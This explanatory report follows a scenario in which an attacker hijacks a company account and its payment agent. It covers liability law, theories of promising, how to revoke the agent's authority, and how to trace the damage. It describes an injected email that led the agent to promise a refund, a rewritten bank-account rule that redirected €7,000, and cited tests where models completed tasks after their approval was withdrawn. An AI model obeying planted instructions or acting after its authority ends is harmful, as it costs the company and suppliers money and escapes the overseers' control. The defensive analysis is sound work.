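Suppose first that the company banks in New York. The attacker changed the agent's rule, and the agent sent the payment through the company's normal connection to the bank. The bank can argue that the company had authorised the agent to pay this vendor, so the order was authorised and only the account number was wrong. If this fails, it can argue that the order passed a reasonable security procedure. The exception in section 4A-203 probably would not apply, because the attacker got in through the manager's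 account, which is part of the company's own systems.

The company will therefore probably lose the whole €7,000. It still owes the vendor for the genuine invoices, so it will have paid €14,000 to settle €7,000 of bills. Its best chance of recovering the money is to show that the order was unauthorised and that the bank skipped an agreed check, such as calling before the first payment to a new account. The bank would then owe it €7,000 plus interest.

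If the false details had come from an injected email instead, the company could argue that the exception applies, because the sender would have obtained no password and might never have had access to the company's payment systems. But the company would first have to persuade a court that the order was unauthorised, which is harder when nobody took over an account and the company's own agent sent the payment.

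In the euro area, the company could also ask whether the bank compared the vendor's name with the account number. Since October 2025, banks there have had to offer this check before a euro transfer, although companies can opt out for payments sent in batches. If the bank failed to make a required check and the money went to the wrong account as a result, the bank must refund the payment. If the bank reported a mismatch and the agent paid anyway, the company has a much weaker claim to a refund.

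Suppose the attacker took over a consumer's agent in the same way, US rules applied, and the loss was $7,000. This looks more like the CFPB's example of a hacked phone than a relative overspending, so the transfer should count as unauthorised. A consumer who learned of it on Wednesday and reported it by midnight on Friday would bear no more than $50. Reporting it later would raise that amount only if more money left the account after Friday.

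| Account and circumstances | Customer bears | Bank bears |
|---|---|---|
| US business; the bank followed a reasonable procedure | €7,000 | Nothing |
| US business; unauthorised order and the bank skipped an agreed check | Nothing | €7,000 plus interest |
| US consumer; unauthorised transfer, reported in time | Up to $50 | At least $6,950 |
| US consumer; the law treats the agent as someone given access | $7,000 | Nothing |
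| EU consumer; unauthorised payment without fraud or gross negligence | Up to €50 | At least €6,950 |
| EU business | Depends on the bank contract | Depends on the bank contract |

Whichever row applies, the account holder should call the bank on Wednesday morning and tell it to refuse further payments from the agent. If the account holder is a US consumer, the bank can then no longer argue that they gave the agent access, at least for payments it makes after the call.

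## Whether anyone is morally bound by the promise

Even if the order for motors was never a contract, the company may owe the supplier something for the €2,500 already spent. Whether it does depends partly on why promises bind people, which philosophers dispute.

### Promising as a power

The company's simplest answer to the supplier is that it promised nothing. *A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006) supports this answer. Owens argues that people make promises in order to hand over authority. Someone who promises a colleague a lift home gives the colleague the right to decide whether the lift must happen. Owens thinks people often want this right for its own sake, apart from wanting to know how they will get home.

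On this view, only the person whose conduct is at stake can hand over the authority. A promisor must intend to take on an obligation and communicate that intention, so nobody can promise by accident. Owens borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes through a wedding ceremony, falsely believing that it is a rehearsal and that an old girlfriend is standing in for his fiancée. He appears to be making a vow, but Owens thinks he is surely free to marry his fiancée the next day.

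The legal scholar Patrick Atiyah disagreed, holding that a promise is valid whenever someone's behaviour can reasonably be taken by others as a sign that they mean to bind themselves. But even this test gives the supplier little help, because it depends on the promisor's own behaviour. Unlike the bridegroom, who said the words, the purchasing manager said and did nothing on Monday night.

The attacker may have made a promise, though. Owens counts a lying promise as a real one, since the liar deceives by taking on an obligation they don't plan to meet. By that reasoning, the order binds the attacker. But under the order, the company was to pay, so the attacker never openly offered to bind themselves. The supplier could reply that a person who promises under a false name has still promised.

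The company's position changes if the two firms had agreed beforehand that any order from the manager's address would be binding. In that case the company used its own power to promise, and it chose to carry the risk of a forged order. Owens treats guarantees similarly. A seller who guarantees that a house won't subside has promised to shore it up or pay if it does, even if the seller never expected it to subside.

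### Promising as assurance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) classes the philosopher Thomas Scanlon's account as an expectation theory, in which breaking a promise is wrong because it betrays an expectation that the promisor created in the person who received the promise. His main rule, Principle F, applies when one person deliberately leads another to expect that they will do something, knows that the other wants to be sure of it, and acts in order to give that assurance. Each must also know that the other understands all this. The first person must then do it, unless the second agrees otherwise or there is a special justification.

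The company never deliberately led the supplier to expect anything, so Principle F does not require it to buy the motors. In *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, van Roojen explains that a promise gives assurance because both sides recognise that breaking it would be wrong. The supplier believed it shared that understanding with the company, but the company did not know the order existed.

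Of Scanlon's principles, only Principle F requires people to do what they led others to expect, according to Pomona College's course notes *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023). Under the others, a warning or compensation is enough. One of these requires people to take due care not to create reasonable but false expectations about their own conduct when others are likely to lose heavily by relying on those expectations. A company that encouraged suppliers to act on emails from one address, and then ignored signs that a stranger was using it, could breach this principle without having promised anything.

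The attacker clearly did wrong. *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee, 2010) reproduces the rule that fits best, which forbids getting someone to act by leading them to expect something in return that you don't intend to provide, when they will foreseeably suffer a significant loss. The rule needs a slight extension here, because the supplier expected the company, not the attacker, to provide the return.

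The Pomona notes point out that all of Scanlon's principles depend on the first party having created the expectation. If the company took reasonable care of its account, only the attacker created this expectation. Does the company then have no duty even to call the supplier?

The company does have a duty to the supplier, but it comes from being able to prevent harm rather than from the promise. In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, Gilbert (1993) describes a walker, Sally, who sees a child fall and break an arm when nobody else is around. Sally has an obligation to help, though she promised nothing and did not cause the fall. The company is in a similar position on Wednesday morning, because it knows that the supplier is about to lose more money and can prevent the loss with a phone call.

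Owens also separates the duty to warn from the duty to keep a promise. In his example, a man predicts that he will join a demonstration, and the organiser saves him a seat on a coach. If the morning's newspapers change his mind, he doesn't have to go, but he must tell the organiser in time to fill the seat. People can take on a duty to warn without meaning to, which is not true of a duty to keep a promise.

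### The €2,500 already spent

Suppose the motors would have cost the supplier €10,000 to make and deliver, leaving a profit of €2,000 on the €12,000 price. If the order ends now, the supplier is €2,500 out of pocket, and a payment of that amount would put it back where it was before the order arrived. A payment of €4,500 would also cover the €2,000 profit it would have made if the order had been genuine and the company had honored it.

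Owens agrees with Scanlon that people who relied on a false expectation should normally get the smaller kind of payment. So the supplier could fairly ask a company that promised nothing for at most €2,500. The attacker owes all of it, but the supplier will probably never find them.

The company's share of the €2,500 depends on how much of the loss it could have prevented. Suppose its staff received a security alert at 08:00 on Tuesday and ignored it. If the supplier had spent €700 by then and spent the other €1,800 afterwards, the company's carelessness plausibly caused the €1,800 loss, and it should pay that amount. That reason doesn't apply to the €700.

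If there was no alert and no carelessness, the supplier had spent the whole €2,500 before anyone at the company could have warned it, and neither Owens nor Scanlon gives the supplier a claim. The company might still offer to pay half, because both firms save time by not confirming every order by phone, and the supplier's loss resulted from that shared habit. But a supplier who always gets its money back has less reason to check unusual orders. Sharing the loss seems fair between firms that have traded this way for years, but less so if this was a first order to a strange address.

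As with estoppel in US law, the company's position is much weaker for anything the supplier spends after Wednesday morning without a warning.

### Why a stolen password is not like a gun

Most philosophers hold that an agreement made under threat does not bind the victim. Gilbert disagrees, and her argument might seem to help the supplier, who could say that if a threat doesn't cancel an agreement, a stolen password doesn't either.

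Gilbert's argument rests on her view that an agreement is a joint decision. If Mike offers to walk the dog at three and Jane agrees to feed it at five, each has openly expressed willingness to commit the two of them together, and neither can withdraw alone. Gilbert compares this to a lock that needs two keys, one held by each party.

She then considers Ben, who agrees to marry Emily while Emily's father points a shotgun at him. Gilbert thinks this is still an agreement, because Ben chose it over a worse alternative, and that it gives him some reason to go ahead, though perhaps a weak one. Ben may have no moral obligation to the father, and other considerations can easily justify breaking the agreement.

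This does not carry over to the motor order, because nobody at the company chose anything. Gilbert illustrates the difference with Betty, who has decided against buying a house. If someone threatens Betty with a gun, she may decide to sign the purchase agreement. But if a trickster covers the page so that she thinks she is giving an autograph, she has not decided to buy, and on Gilbert's account there is no agreement. The purchasing manager is even further from agreeing than the tricked Betty, because Betty at least signed the page herself.

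The argument would apply if the attacker had stood over the manager with a knife on Monday night and dictated the order, because the manager would then have decided to send it. The supplier would also have a better claim than Emily's father, since it threatened nobody. But it would have received the same email whether the manager or the attacker sent it. If obligation depends on what the promisor chose, the supplier's claim to the €12,000 depends on events it could not see. This is a real weakness of such theories, and a good reason to protect the supplier through duties of care and warning, which don't require it to know who was typing.

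Gilbert also says that if Adam deliberately leads Eve to believe they have an agreement, and she relies on it and loses money, Adam is responsible for the damage whether or not an agreement exists. This is another reason to hold the attacker responsible for the €2,500.

### The agent's own "I will"

The refund raises a different problem, because the company's agent wrote the promise. Whether it counts as the company's promise matters even if the customer has lost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reliance theories, such as Judith Thomson's, under which breaking a promise wrongs someone only if they suffered a loss or harm. Under Scanlon's theory, letting down someone who was assured is enough to wrong them. Under Owens's, the customer would have a right to the €900 from the moment they accepted a genuine promise.

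If the agent is only a mouthpiece for the company, its "I will send €900" adds nothing to what the company owes. This fits Owens's theory, in which a promisor gives away authority over their own conduct. The company decides what the agent does and owns the €900, so the agent has no such authority to give away. It is also doubtful whether an AI model can intend to take on an obligation in the sense Owens requires.

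The company may still have promised through its agent. Owens notes that people can intend to do something without knowing much of what it involves. A company that lets its agent grant refunds of up to €1,000 has chosen to honor refunds that no employee will read, but not obviously one that a stranger dictated. An innocent customer's moral claim, like the legal one, is therefore stronger if a false complaint deceived the agent than if the agent merely repeated planted text.

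A second way to see the agent is as a speaker whose statements people use to make plans. Giving information creates duties even if the speaker doesn't intend to take them on. Owens points out that someone who makes wild claims to a sceptical audience can wrong a more trusting person who overhears them. Even if the agent can't promise, when it tells a customer that €900 will arrive on Friday, it is predicting what the company will do. The company should make sure that such predictions have a sound basis, and correct this one before the customer spends €200 on a replacement. It does not have to make the prediction true by paying.

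It is better for an agent to be reliable by saying only what it has grounds for and correcting its mistakes promptly than by keeping every promise it utters. Some operators might want their agents to keep every promise so that customers can always trust them, but then anyone who could trick such an agent into promising money would get it. When a promise is genuine, the company can't simply cancel it, because the power to release a promisor belongs to the person owed. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on AI models.

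### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026; version of 21 January 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It defines principals, who include operators and users, as the people whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Claude should also consider other people's interests, but it should not give weight to their instructions. The supplier and a customer writing in by email would normally not be principals, so Claude should care whether they lose money without taking orders from them.

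A hijacker using the operator's account appears to the agent to be a principal. The constitution's most direct guidance on stolen control covers a more extreme case. If Claude has strong evidence that someone has compromised its normal chain of authority, for example by stealing the model itself, it should stop helping and become passive, but even then it should not deceive or sabotage people. A hijacked purchasing account is a much smaller matter, but under the same approach the agent would pause the suspect orders without deceiving or sabotaging the intruder.

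Under the constitution, Claude also should not undermine "appropriately sanctioned humans" who act as a check on it, for example by telling it to stop an action. So when the company regains control and the manager orders the agent to halt the refund, the agent may object that it promised the customer the money, but it should not send it. Anthropic accepts that this puts human oversight above Claude's broader ethical judgment for now, because training is imperfect and a model may have mistaken values without knowing it.

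Honesty ranks above helpfulness in the same document and applies to everyone Claude deals with, not only its principals. An agent that followed this rule could stop the refund on the manager's orders but could not tell the customer that the payment was still on its way.

The ranking of instructions in the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* would usually lead an agent to obey a hijacker. The document also has a default rule against lying, but that rule is mainly about not misleading the user. It protects the supplier less clearly, since the supplier is usually outside the conversation between the agent and its user.

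Both documents are instructions to a model about how to behave. Even if an agent followed either of them perfectly, the company would still have to decide whether to share the supplier's €2,500 loss.

### Odious debt as a comparison

Governments face a similar problem when a dictator borrows money and then loses power. Lenders usually expect the next government to repay them, but the Russian jurist Alexander Sack described an exception in a 1927 treatise on state debts. He argued that if a despotic regime borrows to strengthen itself and not to serve the state, the debt is personal to the regime and its successor does not owe it. Sack called such debts odious. Later writers usually reduce the doctrine to three conditions: the people did not consent to the debt, they did not benefit from it, and the lender knew this.

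| Commitment | No consent? | No benefit? | Did the other side know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Motor order, €12,000 | Yes | Yes, unless the company keeps the motors | No |
| 2. Bank-account rule, €7,000 paid | Yes | Yes | Yes, the thief is the only beneficiary |
| 3. Refund promise, €900 | Probably, though the company let its agent grant refunds | Yes, if no refund was due | Only if the customer planted the email or saw the fraud |
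| 4. Contract renewal, €3,000 | No, the manager agreed | No | Not applicable |

The comparison works well for the bank-account rule, which meets all three conditions, and for the renewal, which fails the first. It also explains why the refund depends so much on what the customer knew.

The odious debt test gives the wrong answer for the motor order. The supplier knew nothing of the attack, so the debt is not odious, and a strict use of the test would make the company pay €12,000. This happens because the doctrine is an exception to the rule that state debts survive a change of government, so a new government has to show why a debt should not bind it. The company, by contrast, is not bound by an impostor's order unless the supplier can show why it should be.

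The two starting points differ because a dictator, however brutal, actually runs the country. In 1923 William Howard Taft, then US Chief Justice, arbitrated a dispute over debts left by Federico Tinoco, who had seized power in Costa Rica. Taft held that Tinoco's government could bind the country because it had actually governed it. But he rejected a claim by the Royal Bank of Canada over money the bank knew Tinoco would use to support himself abroad. The attacker in the purchasing department never ran the company. A closer match for Tinoco would be a dishonest chief executive who held the job for two years and signed contracts in the company's name.

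Consent is also harder to judge for a country than for a company. Millions of people may have opposed a loan, tolerated it or used the road it paid for, while a company can usually find out whether the manager placed an order. *The Dilemma of Odious Debts* (Buchheit, Gulati and Thompson, 2007) stresses how hard it is to define an odious debt and draws on ordinary private law, including the rules on agents who betray the people they represent. Those ordinary rules are the better starting point for the motor order, and odious debt is useful mainly as a reminder to ask what the creditor knew.

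A warning can change what a creditor knows. *Odious Debt* (Jayachandran and Kremer, 2006) proposes that an international body declare a regime odious in advance, so that anyone who lends to it afterwards does so at their own risk. Lenders would keep their claims on earlier loans. The company can do something similar on Wednesday morning by telling the supplier that the order is false. The notice can't undo the €2,500 already spent, but the supplier should bear the cost of any parts it buys after reading it.

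## Revoking the attacker's authority and stopping pending actions

On Wednesday at 09:00 the company changes the purchasing manager's password. The attacker can no longer log in with the old one, but the agent still has a €4,000 deposit for the motors scheduled for Thursday and the €900 refund scheduled for Friday. Neither payment depends on the manager's password, because the agent makes both with its own access to the bank.

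### What a new password leaves running

An agent can put work in a queue, hand it to another agent, schedule it for later, or reserve something with an outside firm and confirm it afterwards. The system that finishes the work may check only that the request came from a known source and is in the right form, not whether the person behind it still has the authority to make it.

Many services use a standard called OAuth, which lets a program send a token, a string of characters that stands for permission, with each request instead of a password. A stolen token can keep working after a password change. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard way for a program to request that the server that issued a token cancel it.

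The notice cancels the token it names and, where applicable, the underlying grant of permission and other tokens based on that grant. The company should cancel every token linked to the manager's account this way, but doing so may not stop everything the attacker started. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, list what can survive: separate credentials derived from the token, access decisions a service has stored, work a service has already accepted, and actions that run without checking the token.

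Derived tokens are hard to find because some formats let an agent make a weaker copy of its token for a helper agent without contacting the issuer. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) calls revocation down a chain of these copies "largely unsolved". Expiry dates help less when agents are fast. An agent that carries out ten actions a minute can complete up to 600 before a one-hour token expires. South therefore suggests limiting the number of uses. A 20-use token allows at most 20 actions, however fast the agent works. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) also argues for limiting uses and cites an analysis in which a limit cut unauthorised operations 120-fold.

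Stored approvals can also outlast a hijacking. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined eight agents in production use and found that they turn a user's approval into a saved permission. A later action needs to match only the details the agent saved, even if other circumstances have changed. If the attacker approved one payment to the false account and chose "don't ask again", the agent could keep that permission even after the company had changed the password and revoked every token. Such permissions are common because, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes, people who face too many approval requests get tired of them and start granting broad permissions.

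The agent has already sent some requests outside the company. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that revoking an agent's access doesn't cancel requests it has submitted, because only the service carrying out a request can cancel it.

### A cut at the root and a barrier at each provider

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which an agent seems to have stopped but hasn't. A task puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller successfully cancels the task, revokes its token and sees the program exit. But the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still pick it up and complete the reservation. In the purchasing example, the reservation could be a delivery slot for the motors and the message an instruction to confirm it.

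A confirmed cancellation is weak evidence that the work has stopped, because of how the common protocols define cancellation. Under A2A, which connects agents to one another, a cancellation is an attempt to stop a task and does not guarantee that all the work behind it has ended. MCP, which connects agents to tools, also allows a delay between the request and its effect.

The paper's remedy has two main parts. The first is a cut at the root, which is the original grant of authority from which later permissions derive. Here the root would be the authority the company gave the manager's account. Each root has a version number, and a shutdown retires the current version and records this permanently. After that, nobody can use the old version to create, pass on or widen a permission.

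Revoking the attacker's authority does not by itself stop work already under way, so every provider that can carry out an action also installs a barrier. Just before the provider acts, the barrier checks the version behind the request and blocks the request if that version is old. If the provider accepted an action before it installed the barrier, the action stands, but the provider must issue a receipt for it.

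The protocol must also account for messages in transit. Suppose a queue service finds no outgoing messages and then sends one, while the payment service checks its inbox just before the message arrives. Both services correctly report that they have nothing pending, but the message still arrives. To catch this, the protocol gives each message an identifier and requires a matching record that the receiver accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired.

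A checker then returns one of three verdicts:

| Verdict | When the checker gives it |
|---|---|
| Stopped | Every listed provider has a barrier and has accounted for all work under the old authority |
| Not stopped | There is proof that some of that work is still live |
| Cannot tell | Evidence is missing or contradictory, and nothing proves that work is still live |

If a provider never answers, the result remains "cannot tell" no matter how much time passes, which is sensible because the provider may still be about to act. Even a result of "stopped" covers only the providers on the company's list. If nobody remembered to list a freight company, a delivery booking there could still go through.

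The version number must also change at the right time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes attaching a similar number to each plan, stored token or queued task. A checkpoint rejects the task if its number is out of date. But the number rises only when the account's actual permissions change. Resetting a manager's password without changing their permissions might therefore leave the number the same, and the attacker's queued work could still match it. The design also checks other version numbers, which may catch the problem. Suspending and then restoring the manager's permissions is safer, because each step raises the number.

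### How Zhu and Wang tested it

Zhu and Wang's program produced the expected outcome in all 17 test cases they wrote. In the most useful cases, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the controller told it to cancel. The worker confirmed the cancellation but then attempted the action.

| Control | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | The late action went through both times |
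| Cut without a barrier | 1 | The late action went through |
| Cut and barrier | 2 | The barrier refused it both times |
| Cut and barrier, after a restart or with an out-of-date process | 2 | The barrier refused it both times |

The comparison is well designed because the worker scheduled the action before any of the controls took effect, which isolates the barrier as what stopped the action. But the experiment was very small and entirely synthetic. It ran locally, without a bank, a commercial queue or an AI model, and each "action" was only an entry in a record. The researchers also chose the cases and the expected outcomes, so the score of 17 out of 17 shows that the program follows its design, not how often the method would work in a company.

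A second program, which they wrote separately, agreed on all 17 cases and rejected all 44 records they had deliberately falsified. They also proved that the protocol never wrongly reports "stopped" if its assumptions hold. One assumption is that the list of providers is complete, which may be the hardest for a real company to meet.

### Work that someone else has also authorised

The purchasing manager lets the company's agent place orders, and the head of customer service lets it answer customers. Shutting down the agent and everything below it would end the manager's delegation, but it would also stop the customer service work, which the attacker's account never controlled.

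Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose withdrawing a single delegation instead. They draw a map, G, of who has delegated to whom. If the company withdraws one delegation, e, the agents that should lose their authority are:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

Here "reach" means all the agents connected to an original source of authority, and the backslash means "except". The formula identifies agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. The purchasing agent stays active because customer service still authorises it. A helper that only the purchasing manager had authorised loses its authority, even if another company runs it.

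If the company withdraws both delegations at once, the agent should stop. But software that checks each withdrawal separately would leave the agent running, because in each check the other delegation would still exist.

Liu and colleagues tested this on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, running each of 25 set-ups 20 times. In 320 cases across the 500 runs, cutting off everything below a withdrawn delegation would have shut down a shared agent that still had valid authority. VERA kept the agent active in all 320. That result follows almost directly from the formula, so the tests mainly confirm that the software applies it correctly. VERA also assumes that any one valid delegation is enough, and it relies on other systems to deliver revocation notices.

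VERA determines which agents may continue, but the purchasing agent may still have the attacker's order in its queue. If it continued, it might carry out that order under customer service's authority. Zhu and Wang guard against this by recording which authority each task actually uses. A task that began under the manager's authority can continue only if someone else's authority is sufficient for it and a new decision transfers exactly the same task to that authority. If company policy requires both the manager and the finance director to approve a payment, the director's approval alone isn't enough for the payment to proceed.

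### Checking authority at the moment of action

A barrier works because it checks permission just before an action takes effect, and a company can build this check into its systems before any attack. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, tested what happens without a barrier. Five AI models did 18 small tasks, such as updating a ticket. Their instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions for that approval still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions.

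The table shows in how many of 36 runs each model completed the task without authority. The figures for Claude Fable 5 exclude runs its provider refused.

| Model | No signal | Told about the change | Could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

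Telling the agent about a revocation clearly helps, at least with the three stronger models. Letting it look up the status helps much less, because most models seldom did. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12. The tasks were synthetic and each ran once per condition, so the exact rates will not hold in a purchasing department. A notice can also arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures after a notice, the model had sent the final request together with the preparatory one.

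Santos-Grueiro therefore puts the check in the service that carries out the action. In a separate test on software publishing, when the service checked only that the files were unchanged, the three stronger models published to a live system all 12 times after their approval had been revoked. When the service also checked the approval, none of these publications went through. In 11 of the 12 cases, the agent then published to a test system it had separate permission to use, as instructed.

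A program has to check an approval as part of the action itself, because a revocation can arrive between a separate check and the action. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) demonstrates a related failure in a single live run. One session read a file and queued a change for approval, and a second session then updated the file. When the approved change ran, it overwrote the newer version because the software had rechecked the permission but not whether the file had changed.

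The check must also cover the exact action. The company approved payments to the vendor long before the attack, and that approval is still valid. The vendor's record now contains the attacker's account number, which also counts as current. A system that checked the approval and the account number separately would pay the attacker. Santos-Grueiro's method would block the payment, provided the system linked the approval to the version of the vendor's record that existed when the company gave it.

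The method assumes that whoever issues approvals can be trusted, so it would not have helped on Tuesday if the attacker had also used the manager's account to approve the new bank details. It becomes useful once the company revokes what that account approved. Even then, the revocation may not take full effect immediately. When one service gives approvals and another carries out the action, the first issues a single-use permission that can remain valid after a revocation until it expires. In the tests, these permissions lasted at most ten seconds. The whole process took about 50 milliseconds, and the method's extra checks added less than one millisecond on average, so speed is a poor reason to leave them out.

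### When apparent authority ends

A company can end its agent's actual authority at once, without telling anyone outside. Apparent authority can outlast it because it depends on what outsiders reasonably believe. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, apparent authority continues after actual authority ends, until the other party can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites this section together with *Drew v Nunn*, an 1879 English case in which a man had led a trader to believe that someone could act for him. The man later became insane, which ended that person's actual authority, but he remained bound to the trader, who had no notice of the change.

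This rule does not give the attacker any lasting authority, because the attacker never had permission. It matters more for the company's own agent. Suppose that at 09:00 on Wednesday the company withdraws the agent's power to place orders, but at 09:20 a queued email goes out confirming the delivery date for the motors. The supplier has dealt with this agent for years and has not been told of the change, so it has a good argument that the confirmation binds the company, even though the agent no longer had permission to send it.

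To shorten this period, the paper proposes that each agent carry a credential that the other party's software checks before every transaction. A revocation would go directly to that software. A supplier that ignored a failed check could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on the agent. If the revocation did not arrive, the supplier could rely on the credential only until it expired. The two companies could also agree by contract that a recorded revocation counts as notice. According to the paper, new legislation would have to settle the matter for anyone outside such a contract.

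The technical details still need a common standard, so on Wednesday morning the company has to rely on ordinary notice. It should notify each business that deals with the agent, because telling the supplier does not change what a freight company reasonably believes about the agent's authority.

### Wednesday at 09:00

If the company changed only the password, all of the following would continue:

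| Still live | What would happen next | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's open sessions, tokens and any added keys | The attacker could give new orders | Ending the sessions and revoking the tokens and keys |
| Bank-account rule | The vendor's next invoice would go to the thief | A block on payments, then a correction to the agent's memory |
| Motor order at the supplier | The supplier would spend more than €2,500 | A phone call |
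| Motor deposit, €4,000, due Thursday | The agent would pay, which would look like confirmation | A block on payments, then removal from the schedule |
| Refund, €900, due Friday | The agent would pay | A hold until the company knows who planted the email |
| Stored approvals | Later payments could go through without a question | Deletion of approvals given since Monday at 22:00 |

The €3,000 renewal is also live, but it is genuine and should go ahead.

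Revoking the manager's authority would not stop the refund, because the agent acted on the attacker's emailed instruction under the permission it has from customer service. Someone has to find the refund in the payment schedule and hold it separately.

The order of the steps matters because some losses grow by the hour:

1. **Cut off the manager's account.** Staff suspend its permissions, end all sessions and revoke every token. They also look for keys, devices and helper agents that the attacker may have added. South recommends deleting a compromised agent's identity entirely, because one that has only lost its credentials may keep its registration and the trust of other systems.
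2. **Block payments and messages.** The bank refuses payments from the agent, and the mail system holds its outgoing email.
3. **Call the supplier.** No setting in the company's systems can stop work in someone else's factory.
4. **Pause the queue, the schedule and any helper agents.** Staff save a copy before they remove anything, because they will need it to trace what the attacker did.
5. **Remove the stored approvals and the false bank details.**
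6. **Restart genuine work.** The manager approves the renewal again from the recovered account, and the agent returns to answering customers.

Two people could do the first two steps at the same time. A complete block on the agent's payments doesn't have to distinguish the attacker's orders from genuine ones, so it can start before the attacker's authority is fully revoked. With payments and email blocked, most queued actions can do little harm, so the queue can wait until after the phone call to the supplier, who may already be cutting metal.

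Restarting also needs care. Suppose the agent sent the bank the €3,000 payment request for the renewal at 08:58, and the connection dropped before the bank replied. If staff assume the payment failed and send it again, the company may pay twice. Zhou and Zhang advise recording such a request as unresolved and checking its outcome with the service.

At 10:00 the company might find that some of the agent's actions have stopped and others haven't. The bank has confirmed that it is refusing the agent's payments and has none pending, so those have stopped. The supplier's phone goes to voicemail and its factory is probably still working on the motors, so the order has not stopped. A freight company may have received a booking but can't look it up before noon, so the status of that booking is unknown until then.

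## Tracing which commitments the attacker produced

Once payments and outgoing email are blocked, the company can start working out which of the agent's commitments came from the attacker. Readers of the worked example already know the answer, but real staff would start on Wednesday morning with an unfamiliar bank account, a login from an unknown device and a long log.

### Dating the compromise window

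The company ends the window when it revokes the attacker's last password, session or token. The start is harder to date, because the login on Monday at 22:00 is only the earliest trace of the attacker that anyone has found. The attacker may have stolen an open session days earlier and spent the time reading the manager's email.

Liu and Jajodia explain in *Multi-Phase Damage Confinement in Database Systems for Intrusion Tolerance* that accurate detection usually involves a fairly long delay, especially when a detector works by looking for unusual behaviour. One odd order proves little, and a detector that reacted to every one would raise too many false alarms.

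Issuers of digital certificates can record this kind of uncertainty. A certificate links a cryptographic key to a name, such as a website's, and the issuer revokes it if someone steals the private key. Under the internet standard RFC 5280, *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper et al., 2008), each revoked certificate has a revocation date, which is when the issuer processed the revocation. The issuer can also add an invalidity date, the possibly earlier date on which "it is known or suspected that the private key was compromised".

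Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tells issuers to move the revocation date itself back if they learn that a key was compromised earlier. Mozilla acknowledges that this departs from the standard's best practice, but does it because some software treats the revocation date as the start of the compromise. Similarly, if the company records only that it revoked the manager's access on Wednesday at 09:00, a program that checks this date will accept every order the attacker sent before then. The company should also record when it suspects the compromise began, and make sure its software uses that date.

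It also helps to record the earliest time the attack could have begun. Suppose IT staff inspected the manager's laptop and reset all the logins on Friday at 17:00. The attacker then gained control between Friday at 17:00 and Monday at 22:00, so the window lasted between 35 and 112 hours. Staff should review commitments from all 112 hours, but the date of a Saturday order is not enough to conclude that the attacker gave it.

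Dates don't help much with the refund, because the planted email may be older than the window. The company has to find that email and trace what the agent did after reading it.

### Following what each action read and wrote

*Recovery from Malicious Transactions* (Ammann, Jajodia and Liu, 2002) studies this problem in databases, where an attacker's changes have already been saved and genuine users have relied on some of them. Restoring an old backup removes the attacker's changes, but also everyone else's work since the backup. The paper proposes instead to trace the damage through the records that each transaction read and wrote.

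Applied to an agent, the method has four steps:

1. List the actions known to be the attacker's.
2. Mark every record that those actions wrote.
3. Add to the list any later action that read a marked record, unless a clean action had overwritten the record first.
4. Mark what the added actions wrote and return to step 3. Stop when a full pass adds nothing.

The company's log might contain these actions:

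| Action | What it read | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker orders motors | Nothing | Motor order |
| Attacker changes a vendor's bank details | Nothing | Vendor's account number |
| Manager renews a contract by phone | Existing contract | Renewal |
| Agent pays the vendor's invoice | Invoice, vendor's account number | €7,000 payment |
| Agent schedules the motor deposit | Motor order | €4,000 deposit |
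| Agent promises a refund | Planted email | Refund promise |
| Agent schedules the refund | Refund promise | €900 payment |

If staff start with the changed bank details, the method marks the vendor's account number. The agent read that number when it paid the invoice, so the method adds the €7,000 payment to the list. Nothing else read the account number or the payment, so the search stops. The renewal stays off the list because it drew only on the existing contract. If staff start with the motor order, the method adds the €4,000 deposit in the same way.

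Neither search finds the refund, because the agent based it on an email that the hijacked account did not write. Once staff discover the email and list it as an attack, the next two passes add the promise and the scheduled payment. The method finds only the consequences of attacks that someone has already noticed. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the same limit for an agent's memory, where repairs can cover only the affected records that someone has discovered.

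The result also depends on how finely the log separates records. Suppose the agent keeps all its scheduled payments in one file. The motor deposit changes that file, and the agent rereads it before paying €3,000 for the renewal, so the genuine renewal payment looks tainted. Logging each scheduled payment as a separate record avoids this error.

A log can record where each part of a payment came from. The €7,000 came from a genuine invoice, and only the account number came from the attacker. *MemLineage* (2026) demonstrates this kind of tracing in four scripted payment scenarios. When an attacker's note supplied the recipient, or both the recipient and the amount, the program replaced those values with the ones on a trusted bill. When the only evidence came from outside, it blocked the payment.

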